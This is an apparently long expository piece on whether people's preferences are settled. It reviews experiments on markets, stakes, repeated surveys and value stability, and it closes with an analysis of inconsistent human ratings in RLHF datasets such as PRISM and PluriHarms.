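Trying everything takes a lot of effort, so *Improving Preference Assessment* (Carlson and Bond, 2006) tested an easier kind of preparation. Before learning about the actual backpacks they would choose from, for instance, some students read that packs can be canvas, nylon, polyester or rubber and that padding can be thick or thin. Carlson and Bond expected them to react to each feature ("I like nylon") and rely on those reactions later, which would reduce the effect of irrelevant influences.

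The experiments tested three influences on students' choices. The first was a decorative picture on the page, of either clouds or dollar bills. The second was whether students were asked which of two holiday bookings they would keep or which they would cancel. The third was an extra hotel that was plainly worse than hotel B but not plainly worse than hotel A. Adding such an option usually makes B more popular. In the last study, students wrote their own list of relevant features instead of reading one.

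| Share choosing | Without preparation | With preparation |
|---|---|---|
| The cheaper backpack: clouds, then dollar bills | 11%, 47% | 29%, 7% |
| The holiday with no extremes: cancelling, then keeping | 44%, 64% | 60%, 64% |
| Hotel B: two hotels, then three | 55%, 79% | 82%, 75% |
| Hotel B, with students writing their own list: two hotels, then three | 56%, 76% | 58%, 61% |

In all four studies, Carlson and Bond found a significant effect of context without preparation and no significant effect with it. This is weaker evidence than a direct test of whether preparation reduced the effect, especially because the smallest study had only 68 students. In a follow-up, students rated features slightly faster if they had seen them before (4.41 seconds on average, compared with 4.55), which fits the idea that they had already formed a reaction.

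When only two hotels were available, 55% of unprepared students chose B, compared with 82% of those who had read the list. Reading the list seems to have changed what students wanted, as well as protecting them from the third hotel's influence. As with the master list of objectives, it is unclear whether reading it reminded students of what they wanted or persuaded them. Writing their own lists had almost no such effect, so that method is more attractive when the aim is to leave people's preferences unchanged. But it works only if people know the product well enough to think of its features, as students do with hotels. Carlson and Bond did not test whether people still endorse their choices later after using either method.

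### Tastes that take longer to form

Hoeffler and Ariely distinguish between a person who becomes more precise about what she wants and one whose wants change. Many beer drinkers start with light, sweet beers and later prefer bitter ones. Someone who tried a few beers in a laboratory might quickly settle on how much bitterness she would accept and give the same answer all afternoon. Five years later she might want twice as much. It would be hard to tell whether she had discovered that she liked bitterness or had acquired the taste by drinking beer. The longest of these experiments followed people for a week, so none could show such a change.

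Most of the experiments also involved things that people could try often with little to lose. Delaney and colleagues expect learning to be harder when a single try is a big commitment with a lot at stake, as with a house, a job or a life partner. A player who dislikes an imaginary fruit loses a few points and goes back to bread in the next round, but someone who dislikes her new house may have to live in it for years.

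## Markets, repetition and high stakes

One popular claim is that people learn what they want by choosing often. Another is that they work it out when enough depends on the choice. The first suggests that someone buying coffee, after years of practice, is more likely to have a settled preference than someone buying a house, who has had little. The second suggests the opposite, because the house buyer has a great deal to lose and the coffee drinker risks only the price of a cup. Economists have tested the first claim by comparing people who trade often with people who rarely do, and the second by raising what people can earn in laboratory tasks.

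### Are frequent traders surer of what they want?

Suppose a researcher hands out mugs and chocolate bars at random, then offers everyone a swap. If 70% of people prefer mugs, 30% of those holding a mug and 70% of those holding chocolate should swap, which averages 50%. People usually swap less often, a reluctance economists call the endowment effect. It matters here because someone with a settled preference for the mug should leave with the mug, whichever item she received.

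The economist John List ran experiments of this kind with people who trade sports cards and memorabilia. Engelmann and Hollard (2009) review his results in *A Shock Therapy Against the “Endowment Effect”*. In a 2003 experiment with unique collectors' items, List found no significant reluctance to trade among people who made at least six trades a month, most of whom had been trading for several years. Less active traders were reluctant. In 2004 he used mugs and chocolate bars, and only people who traded cards at least eleven times a month were less reluctant than the rest. List suggested that experienced traders may be more certain of their preferences, or of what things are worth.

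But trading may not have caused the difference. A person who swaps things easily will probably trade more, and one who trades badly may lose money and leave. The people still trading six times a month would then differ from everyone else even if none of them had learned anything. List therefore also had participants trade in four sessions a week apart, and their reluctance declined but did not disappear. In a later study, he, Ali Hortaçsu and other researchers recruited people with no trading background and gave them incentives to trade on eBay for two months. PsyPost reports that the endowment effect shrank and that their brain activity came to resemble that of experienced traders. These people had not set out to become traders, so this is better evidence that trading itself reduces the reluctance.

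It does not show what the traders learned. Engelmann and Hollard point out that it is hard to see why dealing in sports cards would help anyone decide between a mug and a chocolate bar. They distinguish uncertainty about which item a person would rather have (choice uncertainty) from uncertainty about the exchange itself (trade uncertainty), such as whether the other person is cheating her or whether giving away a present will offend someone. Experience with cards could plausibly reduce trade uncertainty for any kind of good, but slowly, because people who are nervous about trading avoid the trades that would show them there was nothing to fear.

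To separate the two, Engelmann and Hollard ran an experiment with 74 students in Martinique. The students had three rounds of trading with one another, first with coffee and rice, then crisps and cola, then notepads and pens. In half of the sessions, students could choose whether to trade, and they kept whatever they held at the end of each round. In the other sessions, students who still had the kind of item they started with had to give it back, so they had to trade to take anything home. Afterwards, each student filled in a survey, received either a rewritable DVD or a pack of paper as a reward, and could privately swap it for the other.

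After free trade, an average of 31.9% swapped. After forced trade, 46.3% did, close to the 50% expected of people who ignore what they own. Both groups had handled the same goods for the same time, so the forced traders had little extra opportunity to learn their tastes, and none of the practice goods appeared in the final test. But the samples were small, and the difference between the groups fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Students may also have concluded from the forced rounds that the experimenters wanted them to trade. Engelmann and Hollard reply in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"* (2010) that a wish to please the experimenter is also a concern about the exchange rather than the goods.

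If they are right, List's frequent traders don't necessarily have firmer preferences about mugs than anyone else. A swapping rate of 50% wouldn't prove that they do, because people with no preference who tossed a coin would also swap half the time.

Practice on one side of a market may also fail to carry over to the other. Most people buy things every day but almost never sell anything. A woman who has bought coffee mugs for 20 years might know exactly which mug she likes and still have no idea what price she would sell it for.

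### Children, juice and crisps

List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, measured more directly whether market experience makes choices consistent. They approached young people aged 6 to 18 at an American shopping mall during a sports card show. Each received 11 sheets offering different combinations of juice boxes and bags of crisps, and picked a favourite from each sheet. The experimenter then gave them the combination they had picked on one of the sheets.

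The researchers counted contradictions between the choices. Suppose a girl picks two juices and two bags of crisps when she could have had one juice and four bags. On another sheet, she picks one juice and four bags when she could have had three juices and two bags. The first choice suggests that she prefers two juices and two bags. But on the second sheet she turned down those same items plus an extra juice, and took the combination she had rejected on the first. If she would always rather have more, no single ranking explains both choices.

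In the first round, in November 2000, young people who already took part in the card market had fewer than two contradictions on average, compared with about four and a half for the others. Across both rounds, 66% of market participants made choices that fitted a single ranking, compared with 34% of the rest. To find out how much of this difference was due to selection, List and Millimet gave some non-participants about $25 worth of cards and memorabilia and told them that dealers at the show would be interested. They assigned the gift by hour of arrival. Seven months later, the researchers invited everyone back to choose between packs of gum and chocolate bars.

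Only 73 of the 219 original non-participants returned. The number of contradictions fell by 1.93 on average among those who had received cards and traded them, and rose by 0.09 among those who had received nothing and stayed out of the market. List and Millimet estimate that market participation is associated with about 2.3 fewer contradictions in the whole sample, but only 1.3 fewer in the part of the sample where the gifts drew people into the market. So nearly half of the raw difference seems to come from the kind of person who joins a card market.

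Ten young people did not behave as the design required. Two never traded their gift, and eight who received nothing started trading anyway. In *Bounding the Impact of Market Experience on Rationality* (2005), List and Millimet calculate the range of possible effects given these exceptions. They estimate that market experience made a young person between 6.4 and 36.9 percentage points more likely to become more consistent. Its estimated effect on the chance of having no contradictions at all ranges from a fall of 1.6 points to a rise of 29 points, so experience may not have helped young people avoid contradictions entirely. The published version of *The Market*, which uses data from more than 800 people, also concludes that market experience makes choices more consistent.

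The effect appears to be real, but its size is uncertain. It concerns coherence within a session of about ten minutes, and a boy could achieve that by deciding on the spot to take as many crisps as possible. List and Millimet used a measure that allowed tastes to change between November and June. This was sensible for studying consistency, but it means the results provide little evidence about whether the tastes lasted.

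List and Millimet also set up markets in which all the buyers were children who had made inconsistent choices. After a few rounds, prices were close to what standard theory predicts, but the sellers got most of the gains. When the buyers were experienced and consistent, buyers and sellers shared the gains more evenly. A price close to the predicted one is therefore poor evidence that the buyers had settled preferences, and buyers without them may pay more.

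### Bids that follow the price

Traders in a repeated market see a price after every round. According to the discovered preference hypothesis, seeing these prices helps them find out what they want. *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2003) sets out a rival explanation, the shaping hypothesis, in which traders' bids simply follow the price. Tufano tested this hypothesis with vinegar and Lucozade.

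Shaping can make a market appear to correct people's mistakes. People usually ask more to give up an object than they would pay to get it, and in several experiments this gap shrank as the market was repeated. Many of those experiments used an auction in which buyers pay the second-highest bid and sellers receive the second-lowest asking price.

Suppose five buyers bid £1, £2, £3, £4 and £5 for a mug, and the price is the second-highest bid, £4. Five owners of the same kind of mug ask for £5, £6, £7, £8 and £9, and their price is the second-lowest of these, £6. The average bid is £3 and the average asking price is £7, a gap of £4. If everyone then moves halfway towards the price in their own market, the averages become £3.50 and £6.50, and the gap falls to £3 even though nobody has learned anything about mugs.

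Jack Knetsch, Fang-Fang Tang and Richard Thaler reported results in 2001 that fit this explanation. They had groups of ten people take part in repeated auctions for mugs. When the second-best offer set the price, bids rose and asking prices fell. When the ninth-best offer set it, bids fell and asking prices rose, so repetition widened the gap between them. If people had been discovering what a mug was worth to them, the pricing rule should not have changed whether their bids and asking prices rose or fell.

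Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, describe this result and report their own experiment, which controls for shaping. The gap between buying and selling prices still shrank with repetition, so shaping can't fully explain why it shrinks. Preference reversals did not become less common, although other experimenters have reduced them by charging people money each time they contradict themselves, which rarely happens in ordinary markets.

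Shaping is hard to separate from discovery because both can move a bid in the same direction. Suppose a lottery ticket is worth £4 to a woman, but she asks for £6. If the price turns out to be £5, she keeps a ticket she would have been better off selling. Loomes and colleagues call the lesson she gets from this "market discipline". She should ask for less next time, and as her asking price falls towards £4 it will first move closer to £5, just as it would if she were copying the market. But if the price is £8, she sells the ticket and her mistake costs her nothing, so she has no reason to correct it. Any further move towards £8 must be shaping.

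In *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016) built two experiments on this idea, in which 204 students sold lottery tickets over eight rounds. The median asking price in each group of five or seven students became the market price. Lottery tickets suit this purpose because students could not resell them outside the laboratory, and because attitudes to risk are personal, so a student should not learn what a ticket is worth to her from other people's prices.

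In one experiment, every student owned a ticket with a 95% chance of winning £1 and a 5% chance of winning £50. Before trading, they predicted the price in another group by picking a range from one of two lists. One list started at "£20 or more" and went down, while the other started at £1 to £2 and went up. Both covered every possible price.

| | List starting high | List starting low |
|---|---|---|
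| Median asking price, round 1 | £10.05 | £5.40 |
| Average market price, round 1 | £10.19 | £6.90 |
| Average market price, round 8 | £6.33 | £4.38 |
| Estimated price after many more rounds | £6.35 | £4.75 |

Participants set their first asking price before seeing any market price, so the market can't have caused the difference in round 1. As they traded, both groups' asking prices fell towards £3.45, the ticket's average payout, and moved closer together. But a meaningless list still affected prices after eight rounds. The estimates suggest that more rounds would not have removed the difference, though the evidence for this is weaker.

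The other experiment removed market discipline for eight rounds and then restored it. Isoni and colleagues mixed students who owned a poor ticket, worth £3.40 on average, with students who owned a good one, worth £12.60. They arranged the groups so that the price always fell between £7 and £9. In every round, nearly everyone with a poor ticket would sell it at a very favourable price and nearly everyone with a good ticket would keep it, so mistakes would rarely cost them anything. The researchers then regrouped the students so that everyone in a market had the same kind of ticket, which made mistakes costly again. The students' valuations had followed the irrelevant prices. Further trading weakened this effect in some circumstances and strengthened it in others, but did not eliminate it.

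Isoni and colleagues still think it is too extreme to say that preferences are completely malleable. Their students seem to have had some underlying view of what a ticket was worth, which the prices could shift within limits. A defender of discovery could add that a student who is bad at arithmetic might sensibly treat other people's prices as a hint about the odds, and so follow them without any change in her tastes. This explains Tufano's results less well, because people don't need arithmetic to find out how much they dislike vinegar.

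Other studies have found less shaping. In auctions for sandwiches with different risks of food poisoning, List and Jason Shogren found little shaping, and none when people had fuller information about the food. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, found little sign that people moved their bids towards earlier prices, but strong evidence that they lowered their bids after a bad result. A moderate amount of trading eliminated the usual preference reversals, but more trading produced reversals in the opposite direction. A researcher who had stopped after the moderate amount of trading would have concluded that the market had revealed people's true preferences.

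Making a choice often is therefore only limited evidence that the preference behind it is settled. Repetition often makes answers steadier, partly through learning, but people may be learning how to trade or what others pay rather than what they themselves want. Repetition seems to help most when a person also finds out what the thing is like, as the coffee drinker does every morning. The students with lottery tickets learned only the price and whether they had sold, because the researchers did not draw the winning numbers until the end.

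### A month's income for the right answer

A common objection to laboratory research on choice is that students may answer carelessly for a few dollars, but people get things right when the stakes are high. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 1,236 university students in Nairobi, where a research budget could pay for very large rewards. They randomly assigned students to a possible bonus of either about $1.30 or about $130, the larger of which was more than the typical student's monthly income. All the students had first answered a different set of questions for no bonus.

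In one question, 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers but gives a positive result for 9.6% of women without cancer. The students had to estimate the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. Of 1,000 women screened, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, but so do about 95 of the 990 women without it. The answer is 8 out of about 103, or just under 8%. People tend to guess far higher because they neglect how rare the disease is. Other questions tested whether an irrelevant number influenced students' estimates, whether they could work out which cards to turn over to check a rule, and whether they could resist an obvious but wrong answer to a short puzzle.

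Students spent no more time on the questions with the small bonus ($1.30) than with no bonus. With the large bonus ($130, a month's income), they spent about 40% more time, so they were clearly trying harder. Yet in five of the six kinds of task, they made about as many errors with the large bonus as with the small one. They improved significantly only on the short puzzles, by about 0.2 standard deviations. Even with the large bonus, between 40% and 90% of answers were wrong, depending on the task. A group of 68 researchers and students had predicted that performance would improve by about 25% with the small bonus and by another 25% with the large one.

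Enke and colleagues suspect that many students did not know how to approach the problems, so extra time did not help. Among students offered the same bonus, those who took longer did only slightly better. The students may have sensed this, since those playing for the large bonus were no more confident in their answers.

These results bear only indirectly on preferences, because Enke and colleagues chose tasks with correct answers. A student's estimate of the chance of cancer can be marked right or wrong, unlike her choice between two flats. But a person working out a preference also has to combine several considerations, and she may use similar shortcuts. If an irrelevant number still influences her estimate of a fact when a month's income depends on it, high stakes probably won't stop such a number from influencing what she would pay for a flat. This is an inference, though, because the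 Nairobi experiment didn't test preferences.

Choices that do depend on preferences often change a great deal as the stakes rise. Enke and colleagues cite studies in which people chose differently between gambles when the prizes were larger. They also cite the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. With large sums, people behave more as if they cared only about money. This does not show that higher stakes settle a preference. Someone who rejects an insulting share of $10 but accepts the same share of $10,000 may have firm views on both, since refusing the second would cost her far more. To test whether higher stakes settle preferences, a researcher would need to ask the same question in two equivalent ways and see whether the answers agreed more closely when the stakes were high than when they were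 low.

### Houses and operations

None of these experiments varied both stakes and practice, so we have to infer how house buyers behave from studies of other decisions. Choosing an MBA programme is similar in some ways, because it is expensive and people normally do it once. Yet Bond and colleagues' students often left out objectives that mattered a great deal to them, even when they had already chosen a programme, so the importance of the decision had not been enough to make them think of everything. The trial on life support is harder to interpret, because the patients may have known what they wanted before anyone encouraged them to deliberate.

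High stakes are also likely to be a poor substitute for practice. Market discipline works only if a mistake harms the person who makes it, she notices, and she soon gets another chance. Someone who pays £20,000 more for a house than it is worth to her may never notice, because she doesn't get to live in the house she turned down. If she does notice, she may not buy again for ten years. A patient who chooses surgery can't find out how she would have felt without it.

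The house buyer also sees a number from the start, the asking price. Following it is more reasonable than following the price of a lottery ticket, because it contains information about what she could later sell the house for. It is a much weaker guide to how happy she would be living there. If she has only a vague idea of that, the experiments on shaping suggest that the asking price could influence how much she thinks she wants the house, and that raising the stakes would not necessarily prevent this.

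However, high stakes can have more effect in ordinary life than they had in Nairobi, where students worked alone and had only minutes to think. High stakes can lead people to seek out the familiarity they lack. A house buyer can view 20 houses, pay a surveyor, ask friends who live nearby and come back on a rainy day, but she is unlikely to do any of this for a cup of coffee. Viewing houses gives her practice at comparing them, though not at living in them. If Hoeffler and Ariely are right about hard choices, that practice may help her decide how much a garden matters compared with a short commute.

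On this account, high stakes should help most when people can try an option before committing to it. A family can rent in a neighbourhood before buying there, and a worker can sometimes take a temporary contract before accepting a permanent job. A patient considering an amputation cannot try it first. She can ask people who have had one how they feel about it, but she would still have to guess how far her own preferences would resemble theirs.

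## Asking the same people again, in surveys and in AI training data

Researchers who want to know whether preferences last usually study questions they can ask again, because few people buy the same house or have the same operation twice. Political scientists have put the same questions to the same people since the 1940s, and they still disagree about why so many change their answers. Those people may have no opinion, they may have one that the question measures badly, or they may have several conflicting thoughts. AI developers now face the same problem, because they train chatbots on ratings that people don't always repeat.

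### Answers that change at random

Between 1956 and 1960, interviewers asked the same American adults the same policy questions up to three times, about two years apart. The political scientist Philip Converse published the results in 1964. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered at random. He estimated from congressional votes that about 90% of members of Congress would have taken the same side both times.

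Party loyalty was much steadier than opinion on policy. A test-retest correlation is 1 if everyone keeps the same relative position, and 0 if the first answers don't help predict the second. The correlation was above 0.7 for party loyalty and roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for the policy questions.

Converse found that people's answers correlated about as strongly over four years as over two. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the four-year correlation should have been lower. A correlation of 0.6 over two years, for example, would have fallen to about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 over four.

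Converse therefore proposed that some people hold a perfectly stable opinion on an issue and everyone else answers at random. He tested this on a question about whether the government or private business should handle things like housing and electric power. Little had happened between the interviews to change anyone's mind about it, and most people had little reason to think about it. If Converse was right, anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews had no opinion, so their third answer should have been a coin toss. The data fitted almost perfectly, and he concluded that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on the question and that the other answers were non-attitudes.

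Other questions fitted the model less well, which Converse attributed to a small group whose opinions had really changed. He also thought that different people have opinions on different issues, so one person may follow race policy while another follows foreign aid. To check whether the questions were causing the unsteady answers, he picked out people who had raised a topic unprompted in their interviews. Their answers on that topic were much steadier than those of the public as a whole, and began to approach the steadiness of party loyalty.

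Achen (1975) attributed the inconsistent answers to vague questions. Suppose a woman wants the government to build houses but thinks private companies should supply electricity. She has a firm view on each, but a question that combines them gives her no way to express both. She might think of houses in one interview and electricity in the next, and so give opposite answers without changing her mind. Achen estimated how much inconsistency such vagueness would produce and concluded that it accounted for nearly all of what Converse had found.

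### Why a correlation can't settle the dispute

Two hypothetical towns vote on the same yes-or-no question, and each splits evenly. In Northtown, 40% of people hold a fixed view and always report it, while the other 60% toss a coin each time. In Southtown, everyone holds a fixed view, but the question is vague and people sometimes give an answer that doesn't match their view.

If yes counts as +1 and no as −1, the correlation between two interviews is the average product of each person's two answers. The product is always 1 for people in Northtown who report a fixed view, and averages 0 for those who toss coins. The correlation is therefore

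0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.40

In Southtown, suppose the question has a reliability of 0.40, meaning that 40% of the variation in answers comes from people's actual views and the rest from error. The reliability is 0.40 when each person reports her true view about 82% of the time. If the errors in different interviews are unrelated, the correlation between interviews is again 0.40. In both towns, the correlation is the same for every pair of interviews, however many years apart they are.

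A third interview doesn't help either, as the table shows.

| Share who give the same answer every time | Northtown: 40% fixed, 60% random | Southtown: everyone fixed, 82% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 interviews | 70% | 70% |
| 3 interviews | 55% | 55% |
| 4 interviews | 47.5% | 44.5% |
| 10 interviews | 40% | 13% |

Converse's test would fail here too. If someone in Southtown says yes and then no, her answers are equally strong evidence for each view, so an observer can only guess at her third answer, just as in Northtown. An almost perfect fit to three interviews is therefore also compatible with Achen's explanation.

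The towns' answers would look different after many interviews, because Northtown's 40% never change their answers, while hardly anyone in Southtown avoids error ten times in a row. But over ten interviews people may remember what they said or change their minds. A researcher could instead ask a clearer question, which should make answers steadier in Southtown but not in Northtown, unless it also helps people in Northtown form a view. She could also compare people who care about an issue with people who don't, as Converse did. His result supports the non-attitudes explanation, although people who know a subject well may also find a vague question easier to interpret.

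In 2008, Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder averaged each person's answers to many questions on the same broad subject, such as the government's role in the economy. With more questions, the averages became steadier from one survey to the next, and could become almost as steady as party loyalty. The researchers concluded that people have stable views and that single questions measure those views badly.

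If every question measures the same underlying view with reliability r, the correlation between averages of k questions is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With ten questions and a reliability of 0.40, the correlation between averages rises from 0.40 to 4 / 4.6, or 0.87. But the same rise can happen in Northtown if the same 40% of people hold fixed views on all ten questions, either always saying yes or always saying no. Their averages are +1 or −1, while the coin tossers' averages mostly fall near zero and so add little variation. The correlation is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6/10), which is also 0.87. A high correlation between averages therefore doesn't prove that most people have a view. A more informative test would be whether people with averages near the middle, or people who know little about politics, also keep their positions.

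Even if they do, a stable average shows only a stable general leaning. A man who usually favours government action on the economy may work out his answers from a basic value, without having a settled preference on any of the ten policies.

### Conflicting thoughts and ordinary randomness

Zaller and Feldman (1992) proposed an account between Converse's and Achen's. They accept that nearly all the changes in people's answers are random, but they argue that people have several considerations about an issue and answer from the ones that come to mind. Suppose a man knows seven reasons for public housing and three against it, and answers from whichever one he happens to think of. He will say yes 70% of the time, and if asked twice, he will give the same answer 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). He has many opinions about housing but has never combined them, much like someone with a partial perspective.

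Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, tested all of these explanations by repeating a question within a single survey. In most of their experiments, people chose between two imaginary political candidates described by lists of features, answered several similar questions, and then saw the first pair again. In an earlier project with this design, none of the 9,472 people surveyed mentioned seeing a repeated question. Real changes of mind are unlikely within a few minutes, yet across 53 surveys an average of 23% of people switched candidates, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had chosen at random.

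Jenke and King also rewrote four questions from a national election survey to remove known faults. If vagueness were the main cause of switching, answers should have become steadier, but the rate of switching didn't change significantly for any of the four. Jenke and King then tested the idea that people answer from whatever comes to mind by putting the same leading question before both appearances of the repeated one. The leading questions influenced which candidates people chose, but people still switched about as often. This counts against a simple version of Zaller and Feldman's account, though what comes to mind may vary for reasons unrelated to the previous question.

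People changed their answers more often on harder questions. Almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, while 53% changed their answer to a long question that asked them to place themselves on a seven-point scale about environmental regulation. Part of that difference must come from the number of options, because a move from 4 to 5 counts as a change. People also changed their answers more often when they had less time. When Jenke and King gave people only two seconds to choose between candidates, about half of them switched, as if they were guessing, compared with 26% when they had six seconds. In a separate comparison of people who took as long as they liked, switching levelled off at about 22% once they had spent around ten seconds, so haste explains only some of the changes.

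Jenke and King attribute much of the rest to randomness in how people make decisions. In one experiment, they told people only that candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country. People then voted for four offices. Someone who wanted the best chance each time would always choose A, but 45% of people didn't follow a consistent rule of this kind. Across eight such experiments, the average was about half. Some people seem to match their choices to the odds, choosing A about three-quarters of the time. A person who did this would answer two identical questions differently 37.5% of the time, even though she knew A was the better bet.

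Some of these people may have split their votes on purpose, perhaps because they like a balance of power. The 23% figure is also hard to interpret. Most people have no existing ranking of two imaginary candidates, so the figure may combine random choices by people who have a preference with guesses by people who don't. Jenke and King doubt that missing preferences explain much, partly because thousands of studies have found systematic opinions and attempts at persuasion usually fail. That argument is stronger for major public issues than for invented candidates. But their experiments do show that bad wording is unlikely to explain most of the switching, and that a single changed answer is weak evidence that someone has no preference.

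### Values, risks and sums of money

Fischhoff's basic-values position holds that people have a few firm values and work out the rest. If this is right, people's broad values should be steadier than their answers to specific questions. Psychologists usually measure broad values with questionnaires based on Shalom Schwartz's work, which cover concerns such as security, hedonism and benevolence (caring for people close to you).

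*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* followed adults from 2008 to 2020 and reports correlations for nine of these values. The table shows them alongside results from two other studies. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* followed Germans who were 21 on average in 1990, and *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* surveyed people twice. These two studies combine related values into a few broader groups, such as "conservation", which includes security and conformity.

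| What researchers measured | Interval | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nine values, on average | 2008 to 2009 | 0.53 |
| The same nine values | 2017 to 2020 | 0.53 |
| The same nine values | 2008 to 2020 | 0.44 |
| Broader groups of values, Germany | Between successive surveys from 1990 onwards | Roughly 0.43 to 0.72 |
| Broader groups of values, Italy | Between two surveys during the pandemic | 0.71 to 0.78 |

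Over short periods, the interval between surveys made almost no difference to how consistently people answered on the nine values, as Converse had found with policy questions. Most of the inconsistency over one year is therefore probably noise. If nobody's values changed in that year, the one-year correlation of 0.53 is the reliability of the questionnaire. Dividing the twelve-year correlation of 0.44 by 0.53 then gives a correlation of about 0.83 between people's underlying values twelve years apart, which would make values very stable. But a population in which about half the people had firm values and the rest answered at random would also produce a one-year correlation of 0.53.

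The higher correlations for the broader groups may come partly from averaging more answers. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging two measures of the same thing, each with a reliability of 0.53, would raise the correlation to 0.69, and averaging three would raise it to 0.77. A fair comparison between general values and specific opinions would use the same number of questions for both. The correlations for Converse's policy questions are also of a different type, which tends to give lower numbers for the same data. Broad values are probably steadier than opinions on particular policies, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

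How stable a value is also seems to depend on the person's age and how important the value is to them. In the German study, the correlation for conservation rose from 0.46 between the first two surveys to 0.72 between the last two, by which time the original participants were in their forties. In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart. The values that people considered more important tended to be more stable. Personality traits didn't follow the same pattern, which makes it less likely that the result was a side effect of how people use the ends of a rating scale.

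Researchers have compared general and specific questions more directly in studies of risk. They can ask people how willing they are to take risks or how often they do risky things, or have them choose between gambles. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined results for 358 such measures from 579,114 people. People's descriptions of their attitudes and habits were generally more stable than their choices in risk-taking tasks, though stability also varied with age and the kind of risk.

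One plausible reason is that a person can describe her attitude to risk from years of experience, but may never have ranked a particular pair of gambles. She may also have a fixed image of herself as cautious and repeat it whenever someone asks. Her self-description would then be stable, but not a good guide to what she would do with a specific gamble.

Some of the evidence on what people say they would pay for public goods such as wetlands concerns averages, which can be stable even when individual answers are not. Richard Carson and colleagues reported in 1997 that they had repeated a survey about preventing another oil spill like the Exxon Valdez, using new respondents two years after the first, and got nearly the same results. This should reassure an agency that needs an average, since it suggests that the figure didn't depend on the public's mood in one month. But the vote in Northtown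 is also stable, with about half the people voting yes every time, even though most of them are tossing coins.

Asking the same people again would reveal more, but they might repeat their first figure only because they remember it. The students who priced unpleasant noises gave consistent prices even though an arbitrary number had influenced their starting point. A repeated answer would be better evidence of a settled preference if people gave about the same figure in a different format. The wetland survey suggests they might not, since its two formats implied very different average payments.

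### When ratings train a chatbot

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score a language model's answers or choose the better of two. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these judgements, then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted scores.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of these ratings don't reflect genuine preferences. They examined two public datasets with scores on a scale of about 100 points. In PRISM, people rate chatbots' answers during conversations. In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful requests to a chatbot are. The researchers used software to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

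However, similar prompts are not identical, and a careful rater should score some of them differently. The 673 cases in PluriHarms come from 100 people rating seven pairs of requests. The researchers judged only three of the pairs to be equivalent. In the other four, one request was more harmful, such as a request for a more graphic account of cruelty to an animal. The researchers classified 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases as ones in which the rater gave the more harmful request a clearly higher score, as expected.

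The three equivalent pairs are better evidence. People's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of these cases, and by more than 30 in 17%. Averaging over many people can cancel out such differences, but not always. One pair asked, in different words, how to find weaknesses in an app. About 22% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were nearly the same, at 48.2 and 49.3. Another pair asked how to override the safety systems of a nuclear reactor, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Adding more raters would not close that gap. The wording seems to have pushed people in one direction, unless they saw a real difference between the requests. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent.

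The PRISM figure has a similar weakness. In 70 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, the prompts were identical but the chatbot answers were not, so a person may have scored the two answers differently because one was better.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of her similar pairs, compared with 19.9% overall. The two numbers can differ because a median counts each rater equally, however many pairs she rated. Suppose one person is inconsistent on 8 of 80 pairs, and two others on 3 of 5 each. The median rater is inconsistent on 60% of her pairs, but only 14 of the 90 pairs, or 16%, are inconsistent.

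The two figures more likely come from different sets of pairs. In a check on their results, the researchers counted 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM, of which 54.9% were inconsistent, and the median of 56.4% fits that larger set much better. PRISM also asks people to score several chatbots' answers to the same opening message. If the larger set includes those scores, many of the "inconsistencies" are people preferring one answer to another. The 56.4% figure is therefore poor evidence that the typical rater contradicts herself more than half the time.

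### Forty-four repeated ratings

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which the same person had given scores at least 15 points apart to the same answer, from the same chatbot, to the same prompt.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
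| Measurement artifact (a confused or careless rating) | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but not yet firm | 1 | A reply agreeing with a statement about people who lead insurrections, scored 63 and 85 |

These cases show that people sometimes give very different scores to the same thing, but not how often, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The 57% figure is therefore not an estimate of the share of all PRISM ratings that are non-attitudes.

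The labels also depend partly on what the conversations were about. The researchers asked whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content, and decided that nobody could about a routine greeting. Their finding that all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were non-attitudes therefore follows largely from how they assigned the labels. The person who scored the greeting 10, 50 and 100 may have had no opinion of it, moved the slider carelessly, or judged the greeting against other replies she had just seen. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores. With only two or three ratings from each person, they face the same difficulty as Converse did with three interviews.

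### What happens when inconsistent raters are dropped

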